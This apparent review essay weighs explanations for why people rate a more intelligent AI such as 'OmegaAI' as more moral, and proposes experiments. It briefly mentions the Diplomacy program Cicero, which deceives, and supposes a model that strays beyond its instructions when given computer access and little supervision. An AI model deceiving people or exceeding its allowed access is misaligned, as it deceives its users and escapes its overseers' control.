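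Even so, the differences in those three studies are small and depend on the scale. Participants disagreed more about OmegaAI than about Tom, and the effects are close to equal once the changes are divided by the spread of the ratings. Myers and Everett also worried that people might understand the middle of the scale differently for a machine and a man. Their comparison with the average person reduces this problem. On that scale, higher intelligence raised OmegaAI's morality rating by 0.75 in Study 1a and Tom's by 0.72. In Study 1b, the gains were still far apart, at 1.08 for OmegaAI and 0.39 for Tom. Only Studies 1b and 2b therefore give good evidence of a larger effect for AI.

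Participants judged an intelligent machine differently from an intelligent person. In Study 1a, they rated the extremely intelligent OmegaAI at 3.49 for morality, below the 4.25 they gave Tom when his intelligence was very low. If people project anything onto machines, they project the link between intelligence and morality, not the level of morality they expect in humans. The later studies favored humans less consistently. In Study 2b, superintelligent OmegaAI scored 4.51 for moral motivation, compared with 3.94 for Tom before he took the pill.

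### Does a stronger effect for AI count against projection?

Myers and Everett find anthropomorphic bias difficult to reconcile with the different effects for humans and AI. Humans depend on cooperation, so it would be unwise for them to disregard moral reasons. One might therefore expect people to see a closer connection between intelligence and morality in humans than in machines. If people were projecting this connection from humans onto AI, it should not be stronger for AI than for humans.

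But Studies 1b and 2b both used the augmentation design, which could exaggerate the difference because unease about Tom's pill may have limited the rise in his moral rating. That would fit Study 1b but not Study 2b. In Study 2b, Tom's moral motivation rose by 0.84, close to the effect of natural intelligence in Study 2a (0.86), while the effect on OmegaAI grew from 1.26 to 1.75. Study 3 also described a sudden enhancement and found no reliable difference between the targets.

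OmegaAI also had more room to improve. In Study 1b, its morality rating started at 2.43, while Tom's started at 3.99, close to what participants considered average for a person. Dividing each rise by the distance left to the top of the scale roughly adjusts for this. In Study 1a, the rise with intelligence was about a fifth of that distance for both targets, and in Study 2a it was 30% for OmegaAI and 27% for Tom. The lower starting point can therefore account for the small differences in those studies. However, the rises were 24% for OmegaAI and only 8% for Tom in Study 1b, and 41% and 27% in Study 2b, so the starting point explains only part of these larger differences.

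People could also give a borrowed rule more weight when judging a machine than when judging a person. They already have a good idea of how decent an ordinary man is likely to be, so learning that Tom is clever changes their opinion little. They know much less about how decent OmegaAI is likely to be, so the same rule could change their opinion of it more. Myers and Everett's objection works only if people must give the rule the same weight in both cases.

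Myers and Everett's explanation does not fit their data well. They suggest that people see human morality as natural and intuitive but expect a machine to work out right and wrong by explicit reasoning, which would take more intelligence. If so, intelligence should matter more for a machine's moral competence than for a human's. In Study 2a, it raised Tom's moral competence more than OmegaAI's, and in Studies 2b and 3 the effects were about the same. Their tables therefore do not support the claim in their general discussion that participants expected intelligence to increase moral competence more in an AI than in a human.

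OmegaAI and Tom differ much more clearly on trust. Higher intelligence raised trust in OmegaAI by about 2 points in Studies 2a and 2b, but raised trust in Tom by only 0.57 and 0.19. In Study 3, participants expected trust to increase by 18.05 for OmegaAI and 3.55 for Tom, a highly reliable difference. People are very unlikely to have copied the strong link between intelligence and trust from their judgements of humans, where it is weak.

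People also seem to interpret low morality differently in a machine. In Study 1a, participants trusted an immoral OmegaAI more than an immoral Tom (3.10 versus 2.15). Myers and Everett suggest that people think an immoral machine fails to understand moral principles, whereas they suspect an immoral man of malice. Participants can evidently set aside part of what they know about humans when they judge a machine, so if they project a human pattern onto it, they do so selectively.

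### A model of a machine that seems more human

A simple illustrative model, which does not come from any published study, shows how a machine that seems more human could gain more than a person does:

AI morality = (1 − s) × machine default + s × human level.

The machine default is the moral rating people give something they see purely as a machine. The human level is the rating they would give a person of the same intelligence. How human-like the AI seems is represented by s, which ranges from 0 to 1. At 0, people judge the AI as a machine, and at 1 they judge it as they would a person.

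Suppose that the very unintelligent OmegaAI in Study 1b did not seem human at all. Then s was 0, and OmegaAI's rating of 2.43 is the machine default. Tom's rating after he became superintelligent, 4.22, is the human level. If the breakthrough raised s to 0.62, the new rating should be

0.38 × 2.43 + 0.62 × 4.22 = 3.54,

which is the rating participants gave.

This match does not confirm the model, because 0.62 is the value that makes the two sides equal. Myers and Everett did not measure how human-like OmegaAI seemed. The calculation shows only that anthropomorphic bias is compatible with a stronger effect for AI. OmegaAI's rating can rise by 1.11 while Tom's rises by 0.23 because OmegaAI's rating starts lower and moves closer to his.

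It helps to split the rise into two parts:

rise for AI = initial s × rise for human + increase in s × (final human level − machine default).

The first part is the gain that OmegaAI would make if it seemed no more human than before. It can't be greater than Tom's gain of 0.23. The rest has to come from the second part, in which OmegaAI moves towards a human level that was well above it from the start. In this model, then, the result of Study 1b can occur only if intelligence makes the machine seem more human.

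If OmegaAI seemed more human after the breakthrough, it was probably because people thought it had something more like a mind. A similar level of ability cannot fully explain it, because participants placed OmegaAI's intelligence 1.60 points below the average person's before the breakthrough and 1.48 points above it afterwards, which is almost as far away.

The model is easier to test when participants rate several qualities in the same study, because a single value of s should then fit all of them. In Study 2a, s must be 0.67 to match the ratings of moral motivation and 0.54 to match those of moral competence. In Study 2b, the values are 0.87 and 0.74. The two values within each study are reasonably close, which is mild support for the model.

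The trust and danger ratings don't fit the projection explanation well. In Study 1b, participants trusted the superintelligent OmegaAI slightly more than the superintelligent Tom (4.29 against 4.23), so s would have to be just above its maximum of 1. With s at 0.62, OmegaAI's danger rating should have fallen from 4.49 to 4.17, closer to Tom's 3.98, but it ended at 4.51. Adding separate effects of reliability on trust and of capability on danger could explain these ratings. The halo explanation needs the same kind of additions, so the ratings don't favour either explanation.

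Study 3 also fits the model poorly. If people think a superintelligent machine catches up with humans, they should expect its moral motivation to improve much more than Tom's. Participants expected only about a fifth more improvement, and the difference could be due to chance. But the slider had no fixed units, and participants may have judged how drastic a change was relative to where each target started.

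### Does ability make a machine seem more human?

The model is right only if greater intelligence makes a machine seem more human, and seeming more human makes it seem more moral. Researchers have studied both steps, though rarely together. They often ask about two kinds of mental ability, agency (such as planning and acting) and experience (such as sensing and feeling).

Some evidence suggests that a demonstration of ability can make a machine seem more capable of feeling as well as thinking. Ladak and colleagues describe a study by Jacobs and colleagues in which people rated ChatGPT's mind, saw three short prompts with its replies, and rated it again. Ratings of both agency and experience went up. But ChatGPT's replies also sound human, and that may have affected the ratings more than their intelligence did.

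Ladak and colleagues' own survey of 26 entities suggests that people don't attribute much of a mind to a machine because of its ability alone. Among the AIs, Cicero, a program that negotiates and deceives in the strategy game Diplomacy, scored highest for agency, at 39 out of 100, compared with 94 for an adult human. A robotic puppy called Jennie scored highest for experience, at 17, compared with 97 for an adult human. People rated ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock. Ladak and colleagues conclude that people place AI in a category of its own, somewhat like a corporation, with more ability to plan than to feel.

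These scores make a value of 0.62 for OmegaAI look high. None of the 14 systems came that close to a human on either kind of mental ability. But OmegaAI after its breakthrough was an imaginary superintelligence, and people might attribute far more of a mind to it than to Cicero. Human-likeness in the model is also only loosely related to agency and experience, so the comparison casts doubt on the value but doesn't refute it.

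### Do human-like machines seem more moral?

Experiments with robots give some support to the second step. Ladak and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Broadbent and colleagues, which found that people thought a robot with a more human-like face had more of a mind and a better personality. They also report that people who saw more agency or experience in a robot held it more responsible for its decisions in moral dilemmas. In another experiment, people thought more human-like robots had more capacity for language and thought, and were more willing to punish them. Seeming human-like can therefore lead people to blame a machine as well as think better of it.

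The survey shows the same connection across real systems. Participants rated an AI's moral agency 0.28 points higher for each additional point they gave it for agency, and 0.26 points higher for each additional point for experience. The link with experience was stronger for AI than for animals, humans and objects, which suggests that an apparent ability to feel matters particularly for machines. But agency and experience together explained only 11% of the variation in moral agency ratings, and those ratings measured responsibility, not goodness.

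Seeming human can also count against a machine. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (Liew, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people judged the same moral decisions more harshly when they came from creepy robots than from more likeable ones. An unsettling resemblance to a human was one source of creepiness. The model can't account for this, because in it a more human-like machine always moves towards the human level. OmegaAI had no described face or body to unsettle people, so this may matter less for Myers and Everett's results than for robots.

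Liew and colleagues' own survey comes closest to comparing the two versions of anthropomorphic bias, because it measured perceived intelligence, human-likeness, agency and morality together. The 758 respondents, most of them university students in Malaysia, read moral dilemmas on subjects such as relationships, religion and abortion. They imagined asking a chatbot for advice and then rated what such chatbots are like. About three-quarters of the respondents used chatbots at least a few times a week.

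Liew and colleagues measured human-likeness separately from animacy, which is how alive a system seems. They reported standardised coefficients, which give the predicted change in one rating, in standard deviations, when another rises by one standard deviation and the other measures in the model stay constant. Chatbots that seemed more human also seemed to have more agency, meaning autonomy and intention (0.145), as did those that seemed more alive (0.333). Perceived agency predicted perceived morality (0.277). Human-likeness was related to morality only through agency, and this indirect relationship was very small (0.040).

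Perceived intelligence predicted perceived morality directly, with a coefficient of 0.198. It did not reliably predict perceived agency (0.041), and its indirect relationship with morality through agency was close to zero. People who thought chatbots were more intelligent therefore tended to think them more moral, even when they saw no more agency, life or human-likeness in them. People would produce this pattern if they applied a rule for judging humans to chatbots. If they inferred morality from intelligence only because intelligence made chatbots seem more human, the direct relationship should have disappeared.

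The survey doesn't rule out that second version. Liew and colleagues treated intelligence and human-likeness as separate causes and never tested whether one leads to the other. The two were moderately correlated (an estimated 0.48 or so), so intelligence could have made chatbots seem somewhat more human. The measure of human-likeness was also weak. Liew and colleagues dropped the statement that chatbots "communicate in a humanlike manner" because it did not fit well with the others. They kept statements about whether chatbots feel natural to talk to, seem attentive and respond in a lifelike way. These overlap heavily with the measure of how alive a chatbot seems.

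The survey took all its measurements at one time, so it can't show that perceived intelligence caused anyone to see chatbots as moral. Likeability predicted morality about as strongly as intelligence did (0.209), and it too had no relationship with agency. Liew and colleagues had suggested that a halo effect might explain a link between likeability and morality. Their definition of morality is another difficulty, because it covered the ability to tell right from wrong and make moral judgements. That is mostly moral competence, which people could reasonably expect of a more intelligent chatbot without comparing it to a human.

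## Could people be reasoning about machines instead of showing either bias?

Someone who expects a clever chatbot to know more about right and wrong than a stupid one may be making a sensible guess about what the technology can do. People can make that guess without having a good overall impression of the chatbot or comparing it with humans. Participants could also have relied on their beliefs about the people who build AI, the impartiality of machines, or chatbots they had used. If such beliefs produced the ratings, participants were reasoning about machines, well or badly, without showing either bias.

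### Morality as a skill

Behaving well takes ability, since a system that can't tell a medicine from a poison can't reliably avoid harm. Myers and Everett call intelligence and morality "thick" concepts, meaning that each both describes and evaluates, and they accept that parts of morality depend on parts of intelligence. A participant who reads that OmegaAI has very low intelligence might therefore rate its morality low because it seems inept, without thinking it selfish or cruel.

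People seem to think moral judgement is especially hard for machines. *Perceptions of artificial intelligence system's aptitude to judge morality and competence* (Oliveira, Brands and colleagues, 2024) reports three studies with 200 participants in total. Participants read impressions of people's good and bad behaviour and estimated how plausible it was that an AI had produced each one. They generally found this more plausible for impressions of competence than of morality, although in one study the difference appeared only for good behaviour. The difference lasted through the first six months after ChatGPT's release, and participants' general attitudes to AI did not explain it. People who think this way would want strong evidence of ability before crediting a machine with moral understanding, and OmegaAI's test results provide such evidence.

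*People are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* reports nine studies in which people disliked the idea of machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, partly because they believed machines "can neither fully think nor feel". Learning that OmegaAI is highly intelligent addresses the doubt about thinking but not the doubt about feeling, which is closer to the subject of the questions about moral motivation. An explanation based on skill might therefore not account for people's answers to those questions.

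Myers and Everett argue that participants can't have been thinking only of skill, because ratings of moral motivation rose too. This argument works if caring takes no ability. That is roughly true of humans, since someone with very low intelligence can still be kind. But people may doubt that a very simple machine can care at all. If so, greater intelligence should raise ratings of moral motivation more for OmegaAI than for Tom.

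The results of Studies 2a and 2b fit this prediction. OmegaAI gained about two-thirds of a point in moral motivation for every point it gained in moral competence, while Tom gained only about a third of a point. In Study 2b, intelligence also raised OmegaAI's motivation more than Tom's, which Myers and Everett find hard to reconcile with anthropomorphic bias. A belief that machines need intelligence in order to care would help explain this difference. In Study 3, however, where participants estimated the change directly, the ratios of motivation gained to competence gained were much closer, at 0.73 for OmegaAI and 0.62 for Tom.

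Tom's ratings also limit how much skill can explain. His rating for moral motivation rose by more than 0.8 points in both Study 2a and Study 2b, although wanting to help a neighbour doesn't require intelligence. If whatever raised Tom's rating raised OmegaAI's by the same amount, a lack of ability could account only for the remainder, which is 0.40 of the 1.26 points that OmegaAI gained in Study 2a, 0.91 of 1.75 in Study 2b, and 2.38 of 14.19 on the slider in Study 3. This estimate of between about a sixth and a half of the effect is rough, because the causes could be entirely different for a man and a machine, but it suggests that skill explains some of the ratings of motivation and probably not most of them.

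If skill matters, the gains in moral rating should also level off once a machine is clever enough to recognise harm. The small rise in Pilot C, which began with a system like ChatGPT, fits this. But participants in Pilot C answered only the general question about morality, and no study measured moral motivation from a similar starting point.

### The makers behind the machine

Participants may have been thinking about OmegaAI's makers. A company that can build an extremely intelligent system can probably also make it behave well, and it has legal and commercial reasons to do so. Myers and Everett consider a version of this idea, that people assume AI has a purpose and that ethical developers would help ensure it acts ethically.

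They see two problems with this explanation. In the augmentation studies, OmegaAI changed because of a breakthrough in intelligence alone, not because of any decision about its values. Tom's moral rating also rose, but nobody designed him, so the explanation would apply to him only if participants were implicitly thinking of God or evolution.

Readers told only about a breakthrough in intelligence can still assume that the AI has a responsible maker. Several of the descriptions mentioned developers. In Pilots C and D, participants read that the new technique had exceeded the developers' expectations. In Pilot B, they read that the developers had argued OmegaAI would help create vaccines for new contagious diseases, a respectable purpose. Where a description didn't mention developers, readers could still assume that someone had built OmegaAI and remained in charge of it.

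Participants could also have assumed that OmegaAI had a good goal. In the later studies, intelligence meant success in achieving goals, but Myers and Everett didn't specify OmegaAI's goal. A participant who pictured an ordinary commercial assistant would probably assume that its goal was to help its users. A more intelligent OmegaAI would then help them more, and the participant could reasonably raise its rating for motivation to help others. This participant would not be rejecting the orthogonality thesis, because this reasoning doesn't imply that intelligence changes an agent's goals.

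The timing of the ratings makes the explanation less straightforward. A responsible maker would have been just as responsible before the breakthrough, so confidence in the developers should have raised OmegaAI's moral rating both times. It can explain the increase only if good intentions count for more when the machine is able to carry them out:

expected conduct = maker's intentions × machine's ability.

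Greater ability improves a machine's expected conduct if its maker has good intentions, but worsens it if the maker is a gang of fraudsters. A halo effect would not obviously produce this reversal, because intelligence is still a favourable quality in a machine that criminals built. Myers and Everett didn't vary the maker's intentions or ask participants who they thought had built OmegaAI or why, so their data can't show how many people reasoned this way.

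The pilots also gave participants a reason to doubt the developers, who may not fully control the result of a technique that "vastly exceeded" their expectations. Participants in Pilot C rated the superintelligent OmegaAI as more dangerous and trusted it slightly less. But they also rated it as slightly more moral, which is some evidence against an explanation that depends on confidence in its makers.

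A defender of the developer explanation could say that Tom's rating rose for a different reason. That may be true, but the two similar results would then need separate explanations. The developer explanation is most useful for the part of the effect that is specific to machines, such as the larger rise in OmegaAI's moral motivation in Study 2b.

### A machine without favourites

Machines have no relatives to favor or grudges to act on, and participants who think of them as impartial may have counted that impartiality as part of being moral.

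*For Me or Against Me?* (Choi and Chao, 2024) reports six experiments, with 2,794 participants, on how people react to decisions about them at work. In the first, university students imagined being an intern in a workplace dispute, which either a human resources manager or an AI system decided. Other experiments were about allocating resources or assigning blame for a mistake or offence. When a decision went against them, people thought it was fairer and reacted less negatively if an AI had made it. Their belief that AI is unemotional contributed to this. Reminding people that AI can also be biased reduced the difference between their reactions to AI and human decisions.

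Many people apparently already hold this expectation. In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey that Choi and Chao cite, 54% of people who considered racial and ethnic discrimination a problem in hiring and performance evaluation thought AI would make practices fairer, while 13% thought it would make the problem worse. But Choi and Chao's review of earlier experiments found mixed results, partly because the same quality can seem good or bad. For example, a system that ignores personal circumstances may seem consistent and unprejudiced, or rigid and impersonal.

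The main difficulty is that Choi and Chao compared AI with humans, whereas Myers and Everett compared an intelligent AI with an unintelligent one. Neither AI has feelings or friends, so if people simply believe that machines are impartial, they should consider both versions of OmegaAI impartial. That belief would not explain the difference between them.

Reasoning about machines could explain that difference only if people believed that a machine needs intelligence to be fair. This is plausible. An unintelligent system might apply the same crude rule to everyone, which is a common reason for thinking machines unfair. An intelligent one could consider each person's circumstances and still have no favourites, which is the usual reason for thinking machines fair. Choi and Chao's experiments don't test this, because they varied who made the decision and whom it favoured but not how intelligent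 the AI was.

Such a belief could have directly affected the moral motivation scores, because each score averages three answers, one of them about how unbiased and impartial OmegaAI is.

The fairness question may exaggerate the rise in moral motivation, but it can't account for all of it. If the ratings for avoiding harm and helping others had not changed, the average fairness rating would have had to rise by three times the reported increase in motivation, which is 3.78 points in Study 2a and 5.25 points in Study 2b. The largest possible rise on the scale is 6 points, so the Study 2b figure would require nearly everyone to move from the bottom of the scale to the top. More realistically, fairness may have risen twice as much as each of the other two ratings. Those two would then still have risen by about 0.95 points each in Study 2a and 1.31 in Study 2b.

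People also don't always welcome impartiality in a moral adviser. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, report four studies with 2,604 participants. Utilitarian advice aims at the greatest total benefit, counting everyone's welfare equally, and may recommend harming one person to save several. Participants expected AI to make utilitarian decisions, but they were particularly averse to advisers, human or artificial, who gave utilitarian advice. They also disliked receiving moral advice from AI more than from humans. Even when they agreed with an AI's decision, they expected to disagree with it in future more than with a human adviser. Someone who thinks of an intelligent machine as coldly impartial might therefore call it fair but hesitate to call it moral.

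### A pattern people may have noticed

More capable AI systems may behave better, and people may have noticed. Participants may therefore have generalised from their experience with machines, much as someone who has owned several cars might expect an expensive one to be safer.

Some evidence for a real pattern comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash, such as passengers or pedestrians, and one person or several. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) gave similar dilemmas to language models in 75 configurations. Takemoto measured how strongly nine factors, such as age, number of people and whether pedestrians were crossing legally, influenced each configuration's choices, then calculated how far this set of preferences was from that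 of the human participants.

Larger models were closer to humans. The relationship was approximately

D ∝ S^(−0.10),

where D is the distance from human preferences and S is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model acquires in training. Making a model ten times larger therefore reduced the distance by about 21%, and making it a thousand times larger would roughly halve it. Size accounted for about half of the variation between models. Models that worked through a problem at length before answering were also closer to humans, especially if they were small.

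*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024), an earlier study of 52 models, found a similar but less regular pattern. Among the open-source models, larger ones tended to be closer to human judgements, with a correlation of -0.54 between size and distance. But newer versions were not reliably closer, so someone who judged by the latest release could easily have misread the trend. The distance for Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama model doubled from 0.8 to 1.6 between version 3 and version 3.1, and OpenAI's GPT-4o models were slightly further from human judgements than GPT-4.

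A model can also be close to human preferences without having good morals. Human participants in the Moral Machine tended to save high-status people over low-status people, and fit people over unfit ones. Some models, including Claude 3 Opus, did the opposite, which increased their distance from humans. A model that ignored status would also have been further from humans, though many people would consider that an improvement. Takemoto also notes that the Moral Machine mostly reflects the preferences of people in Western countries.

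Myers and Everett cite both studies, but they attribute the pattern largely to safety work. For instance, developers train a model to produce the kinds of answers that people rate highly, and they test it for harmful behaviour before release. According to Myers and Everett, a capable model that never had this training, or had it removed, does not show the same alignment. People who expect a model to be moral because it is intelligent would then be about right, but for the wrong reason. Their expectation would fail if competition led companies to spend less on safety, or if developers released capable models without safety training.

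This argument is plausible, but the two studies provide little support for it. Takemoto mostly tested models trained to follow instructions, because models without that training often give unreliable answers, so the study can't show what safety training contributes. Takemoto also found that release date did not help predict how closely a model matched humans once size was known. If better safety training were responsible, one might expect newer models to match humans more closely than older ones of the same size. However, 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, which left little time for a trend to appear.

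Takemoto chose the Moral Machine partly because developers are less likely to have trained models on its dilemmas. A better match in larger models may come mainly from what they learn about human values from text, which would make it a form of moral competence. Safety training could still be the main reason a chatbot refuses to help a burglar, but the studies did not measure such refusals.

The dilemmas also test only a model's stated judgements. Its choice of which pedestrians a car should spare can't show whether it would stay within its instructions if someone gave it a long task, access to other computers and little supervision. Myers and Everett argue that training on human preferences can make a system behave as if it cares about people's welfare, but that this is compliance rather than concern. A participant who had learned from experience that more capable chatbots behave better would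 have good reason to expect the next one to be more helpful, but less reason to think that it cared.

Ordinary users have had some chance to form a good opinion of AI's moral answers. *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment by Eyal Aharoni and colleagues in which 286 American adults read ten pairs of answers to moral questions, such as whether a man may turn up at his mother's funeral in shorts and a torn T-shirt. In each pair, a person had written one answer and GPT-4 the other. Participants did not know this, and they generally rated GPT-4's answers as more virtuous, trustworthy and intelligent.

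Someone who often read such answers might well conclude that intelligent chatbots have good moral sense. But the experiment tested only one model, so it can't show that people notice a difference between more and less capable ones. Its results also fit a halo effect, since fluent writing could have raised the ratings of both intelligence and virtue.

The dates are also a problem for this explanation. Myers and Everett collected their data in 2023, before most of the models in Takemoto's study existed. Many participants who had used a chatbot would have known GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, but bin Ahmad and Takemoto found little difference between the two (distances of about 0.7 to 0.9 for GPT-3.5 and 0.6 to 0.8 for GPT-4). People could have noticed other improvements, such as fewer offensive replies, but they had little time to observe a trend.

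If people had learned the pattern from experience, those who knew more about AI should have inferred morality from intelligence more strongly. The pilots and Study 1a show no reliable sign of this. In Pilot B, participants who said they knew more about AI made a somewhat stronger inference, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = .146).

### Answers that the questions suggest

Participants might also have had no prior belief about intelligence and morality, and formed one because of how the researchers asked. The word "given" in Study 1a's instructions and the direct questions in Study 3 both suggest a connection. People usually assume a question has a point, so participants may have tried to give the connection the researchers seemed to expect.

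The wording suggests that intelligence matters, but it doesn't indicate in which direction. A participant could have decided that a brilliant machine would be manipulative and rated it less moral than a simple one. The instruction also applied to the question about danger in Study 1a, where the average answers for high and low intelligence were almost identical. Participants therefore didn't treat every question as a request to find some effect of intelligence, unless fears about a clever machine and fears about an incompetent one cancelled out.

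A participant without an opinion still had to choose a number. The scale in Study 1a ran from "not at all" to "very much", and its published description mentions no option for saying that intelligence is irrelevant. The easiest guess may be to match one good quality with another. Such guesses would be very hard to tell apart from a weak halo effect, in which people fill in what they don't know from a favourable impression. The wording would push participants to connect intelligence with morality, and the halo effect would determine how they connected them.

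Two results suggest that the wording doesn't explain the whole effect. The question in Pilot A, about how moral AI would be in the near future, didn't use the word "given" or mention a breakthrough. Participants still gave higher moral ratings when experts predicted greater intelligence, though the tone of the descriptions may have contributed. Liew and colleagues didn't tell their survey respondents how intelligent chatbots were, and those who considered them more intelligent still tended to consider them more moral.

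## Which experiments would separate the explanations?

Myers and Everett varied how intelligent or moral an agent was and whether it was a man or a machine. A halo effect, anthropomorphic bias, beliefs about machines and suggestive questions can each explain much of what they found. Six further tests would vary other factors, and the explanations imply different results for most of them.

The table gives those predictions for ratings of moral motivation rather than moral competence, because almost any explanation allows a more intelligent machine to gain competence. Anthropomorphic bias has two rows, one for each version. Explanations with the same letter in a column predict the same result, so the test in that column can't distinguish them.

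| Explanation | Test 1: other kinds of agent | Test 2: a good quality unrelated to morality | Test 3: a more human-like machine | Test 4: people who link intelligence and morality in humans | Test 5: a machine built by criminals | Test 6: explaining that training sets its goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halo effect | A: intelligence helps every agent | A: rating rises in step with liking | A: intelligence has the same effect | A: no stronger effect for AI | A: intelligence still raises the rating | A: no change |
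| Anthropomorphic bias: rule about humans | B: effect shrinks as agents become less human | B: no rise | B: larger effect | B: stronger effect for AI | A: still raises it | B: smaller effect |
| Anthropomorphic bias: machine seems more human | C: largest for agents that can come to seem more human | B: no rise | C: smaller effect from a higher start | B: stronger effect for AI | A: still raises it | B: smaller effect |
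| Morality takes skill | D: only where ability affects others' welfare | B: no rise | A: same effect | A: no stronger effect | B: little or no rise | A: no change |
| Well-meaning makers | E: mainly chatbots | B: no rise | A: same effect | A: no stronger effect | C: rating falls | A: no change |
| Experience of AI | E: mainly chatbots | B: no rise | A: same effect | A: no stronger effect | B: little or no rise | B: smaller effect |
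| Suggestive questions | A: every agent | A: rating rises | A: same effect | A: no stronger effect | A: still raises it | A: no change |

These are predictions from the simplest version of each explanation, and several of the explanations could be true at once. The halo effect and suggestive questions have the same letter in every column, so none of the six tests can separate them unless researchers also change the questions. Half the participants in each test could get questions that leave out the word "given" and include an extra option, "this information doesn't help me judge". A halo effect that matters outside experiments should still appear with these questions.

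### Test 1: other kinds of agent

Researchers could repeat Study 1a with seven kinds of agent: a human, a chatbot, a chess engine, an animal, an alien, a god and a company. Each participant would read about one of them, described as either very high or very low in intelligence, and then rate its morality. Myers and Everett suggest testing animals and aliens.

A chess engine is a good test case because it can get much better at chess without affecting anyone's welfare. Suppose an engine that used to lose to beginners now beats the world champion. A halo effect should make people rate it as slightly more moral, whereas people who think morality takes skill should rate it the same, because playing better chess doesn't help a machine recognise harm. AlphaZero's low moral agency rating in the survey by Ladak and colleagues suggests that any change would be small, though that survey measured responsibility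 and compared different systems, not better and worse versions of one.

Nobody has any experience of aliens, and aliens have no maker, so if intelligence raised an alien's moral rating as much as a chatbot's, beliefs about AI developers wouldn't be needed to explain the effect. A company is made up of people but has a familiar goal, profit, so participants might think a more intelligent company would just make more money.

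Asking people about animals would help to test the rule about humans. Ladak and colleagues found that people rate AI systems between inanimate objects and ants in the ability to plan and act. If people apply the rule more readily to minds that seem closer to their own, intelligence should raise their moral expectations of a dog more than of a chatbot.

Myers and Everett also suggest comparing language models, robots and whole brain emulations, which are hypothetical computer copies of a human brain. An emulation would be artificial, but its motives would come from a person, so it would be reasonable to apply a belief about humans to it. People who apply such a belief to other machines should therefore apply it at least as strongly to an emulation.

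Most published data on these agents concern moral standing rather than moral character. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024) asked 1,163 Americans which of two artificial beings it would be more wrong to harm. All eleven features tested, including greater intelligence, made harming a being seem more wrong, and a human-like body and helpful social behaviour had the largest effects. The paper also cites earlier studies in which people thought it worse to harm more intelligent aliens, and in which intelligence affected how much moral consideration people gave to animals.

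The data on gods are more relevant, because they concern what an agent cares about. *The Moralization Bias of Gods' Minds*, by Purzycki, Willard and colleagues, used interviews with 2,228 people at 15 sites around the world. At most sites, interviewers asked about two gods, one known for its interest in morality and a local one less known for it. They asked how much each god cared about punishing theft, murder and deceit.

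People credited the local gods with at least some concern in 55% of their answers, compared with 87% for the more moralistic gods. The figure was 83% for a garden spirit on the island of Tanna but 21% for a forest spirit among the Sursurunga. In earlier research in Siberia, Tyvans said that their local spirits cared mainly about ritual and the environment. But when asked directly, they tended to say that the spirits also knew and cared whether people hurt one another.

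These results suggest that people expect moral concern from minds in general, which fits the second version of anthropomorphic bias. If intelligence makes OmegaAI seem more like a mind, people might expect moral concern from it too. But a god that punishes thieves may still be cruel, and Purzycki and colleagues did not test whether more knowledgeable gods seem more moral. The higher figure for the moralistic gods isn't evidence of this either, because the researchers chose those gods for being the most knowledgeable, punitive and concerned with morality.

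Researchers could get closer to an answer from existing data. *Cross-cultural dataset for the evolution of religion and morality project* reports that the same participants also answered questions about how much each god knows. Researchers could therefore check whether people who thought one god knew more than the other also thought it cared more about morality. A positive result would be only suggestive, since religions often teach both beliefs together. According to The Psychologist's summary of his 2013 research, Purzycki suggested that all-knowing, moralistic gods may become easier to promote as societies grow and people can hide their behaviour more easily. Knowledge and morality might then go together in gods because the combination is socially useful.

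People do not always expect superhuman beings to care about human morality. *Religion and Morality*, a review, cites scholars who describe the gods of classical Greece, Rome, China and India as generally uninterested in it. The evidence about aliens is unclear. Purzycki and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment in which people answered questions about what an all-knowing but non-interfering alien species knew. They answered more quickly when the questions concerned human moral behaviour. Across the agents in that experiment, however, people answered faster about socially important knowledge only when the agent could punish. In any case, a quick answer about what aliens know doesn't show that anyone considers them good.

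Culture may matter as much as the kind of agent. *The Minds of God(s) and Humans*, which compares Fiji and North America, describes the Western God as very able to think and act but without feelings. It suggests that European philosophy may have taught people to admire reason and look down on emotion. If so, intelligence may improve people's overall impression of an agent more in Britain than in Fiji, which would make the halo effect in Test 1 larger in Britain. There seem to be no comparable data on companies.

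### Test 2: a good quality unrelated to morality

In Test 2, some participants would read that OmegaAI has a good quality unrelated to intelligence or morality. If its moral rating still rose, a belief about intelligence could not explain the increase.

Researchers should choose the quality carefully. Beauty is a risky choice because people may believe that beautiful humans are good and apply that belief to a machine. Popularity could suggest that users have found OmegaAI honest, and low energy use may sound virtuous. A quality without a clear human counterpart would be better, such as running on computers that are silent and never overheat. Before the main experiment, researchers could ask one group how much various qualities improve their impression of OmegaAI, and ask another whether each quality makes a person or a machine more likely to be moral. They would then choose a quality that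 people like but don't connect with morality.

Participants would also rate their overall impression of OmegaAI, which Myers and Everett did not ask about. In the halo model, the rise in moral ratings should be proportional to the improvement in that impression. Suppose high intelligence raises the moral rating by 0.94 points, as in Study 1a, and improves the impression by 1 point. If silent computers improve the impression by 0.5 points, they should raise the moral rating by 0.47.

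The result might fall between 0 and 0.47. If the moral rating rose by 0.2, each extra point of liking would correspond to 0.4 points of moral rating. A halo would then account for about 0.4 of the 0.94 points that intelligence adds, and something else would account for more than half. If silent computers did not improve the overall impression, the test would fail, because a halo effect depends on that improvement.

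Asking about liking in the same survey can't by itself show that liking is the intermediate step, because people might like OmegaAI more after deciding it is moral. Question order could also matter, so half the participants should rate their overall impression first and half should rate it last. Randomly assigning the unrelated quality would give stronger evidence, with the liking ratings used to estimate how large the halo effect should be. The experiment could also test a matching undesirable quality, such as loud fans, which should lower OmegaAI's moral rating if there is a halo effect.

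### Test 3: intelligence and human-likeness

Test 3 would vary OmegaAI's intelligence and human-likeness independently. One version might have a face, a natural voice and a human name, and the other might be a numbered program that prints its results. Each version would have a very intelligent form and a very unintelligent form.

The two versions of anthropomorphic bias predict opposite results. If people apply a rule about humans to machines, they should apply it more readily to the human-like system, so intelligence should raise that system's moral rating more. If intelligence instead works by making a machine seem more human, it should add less to the rating of the human-like system, which already seems fairly human.

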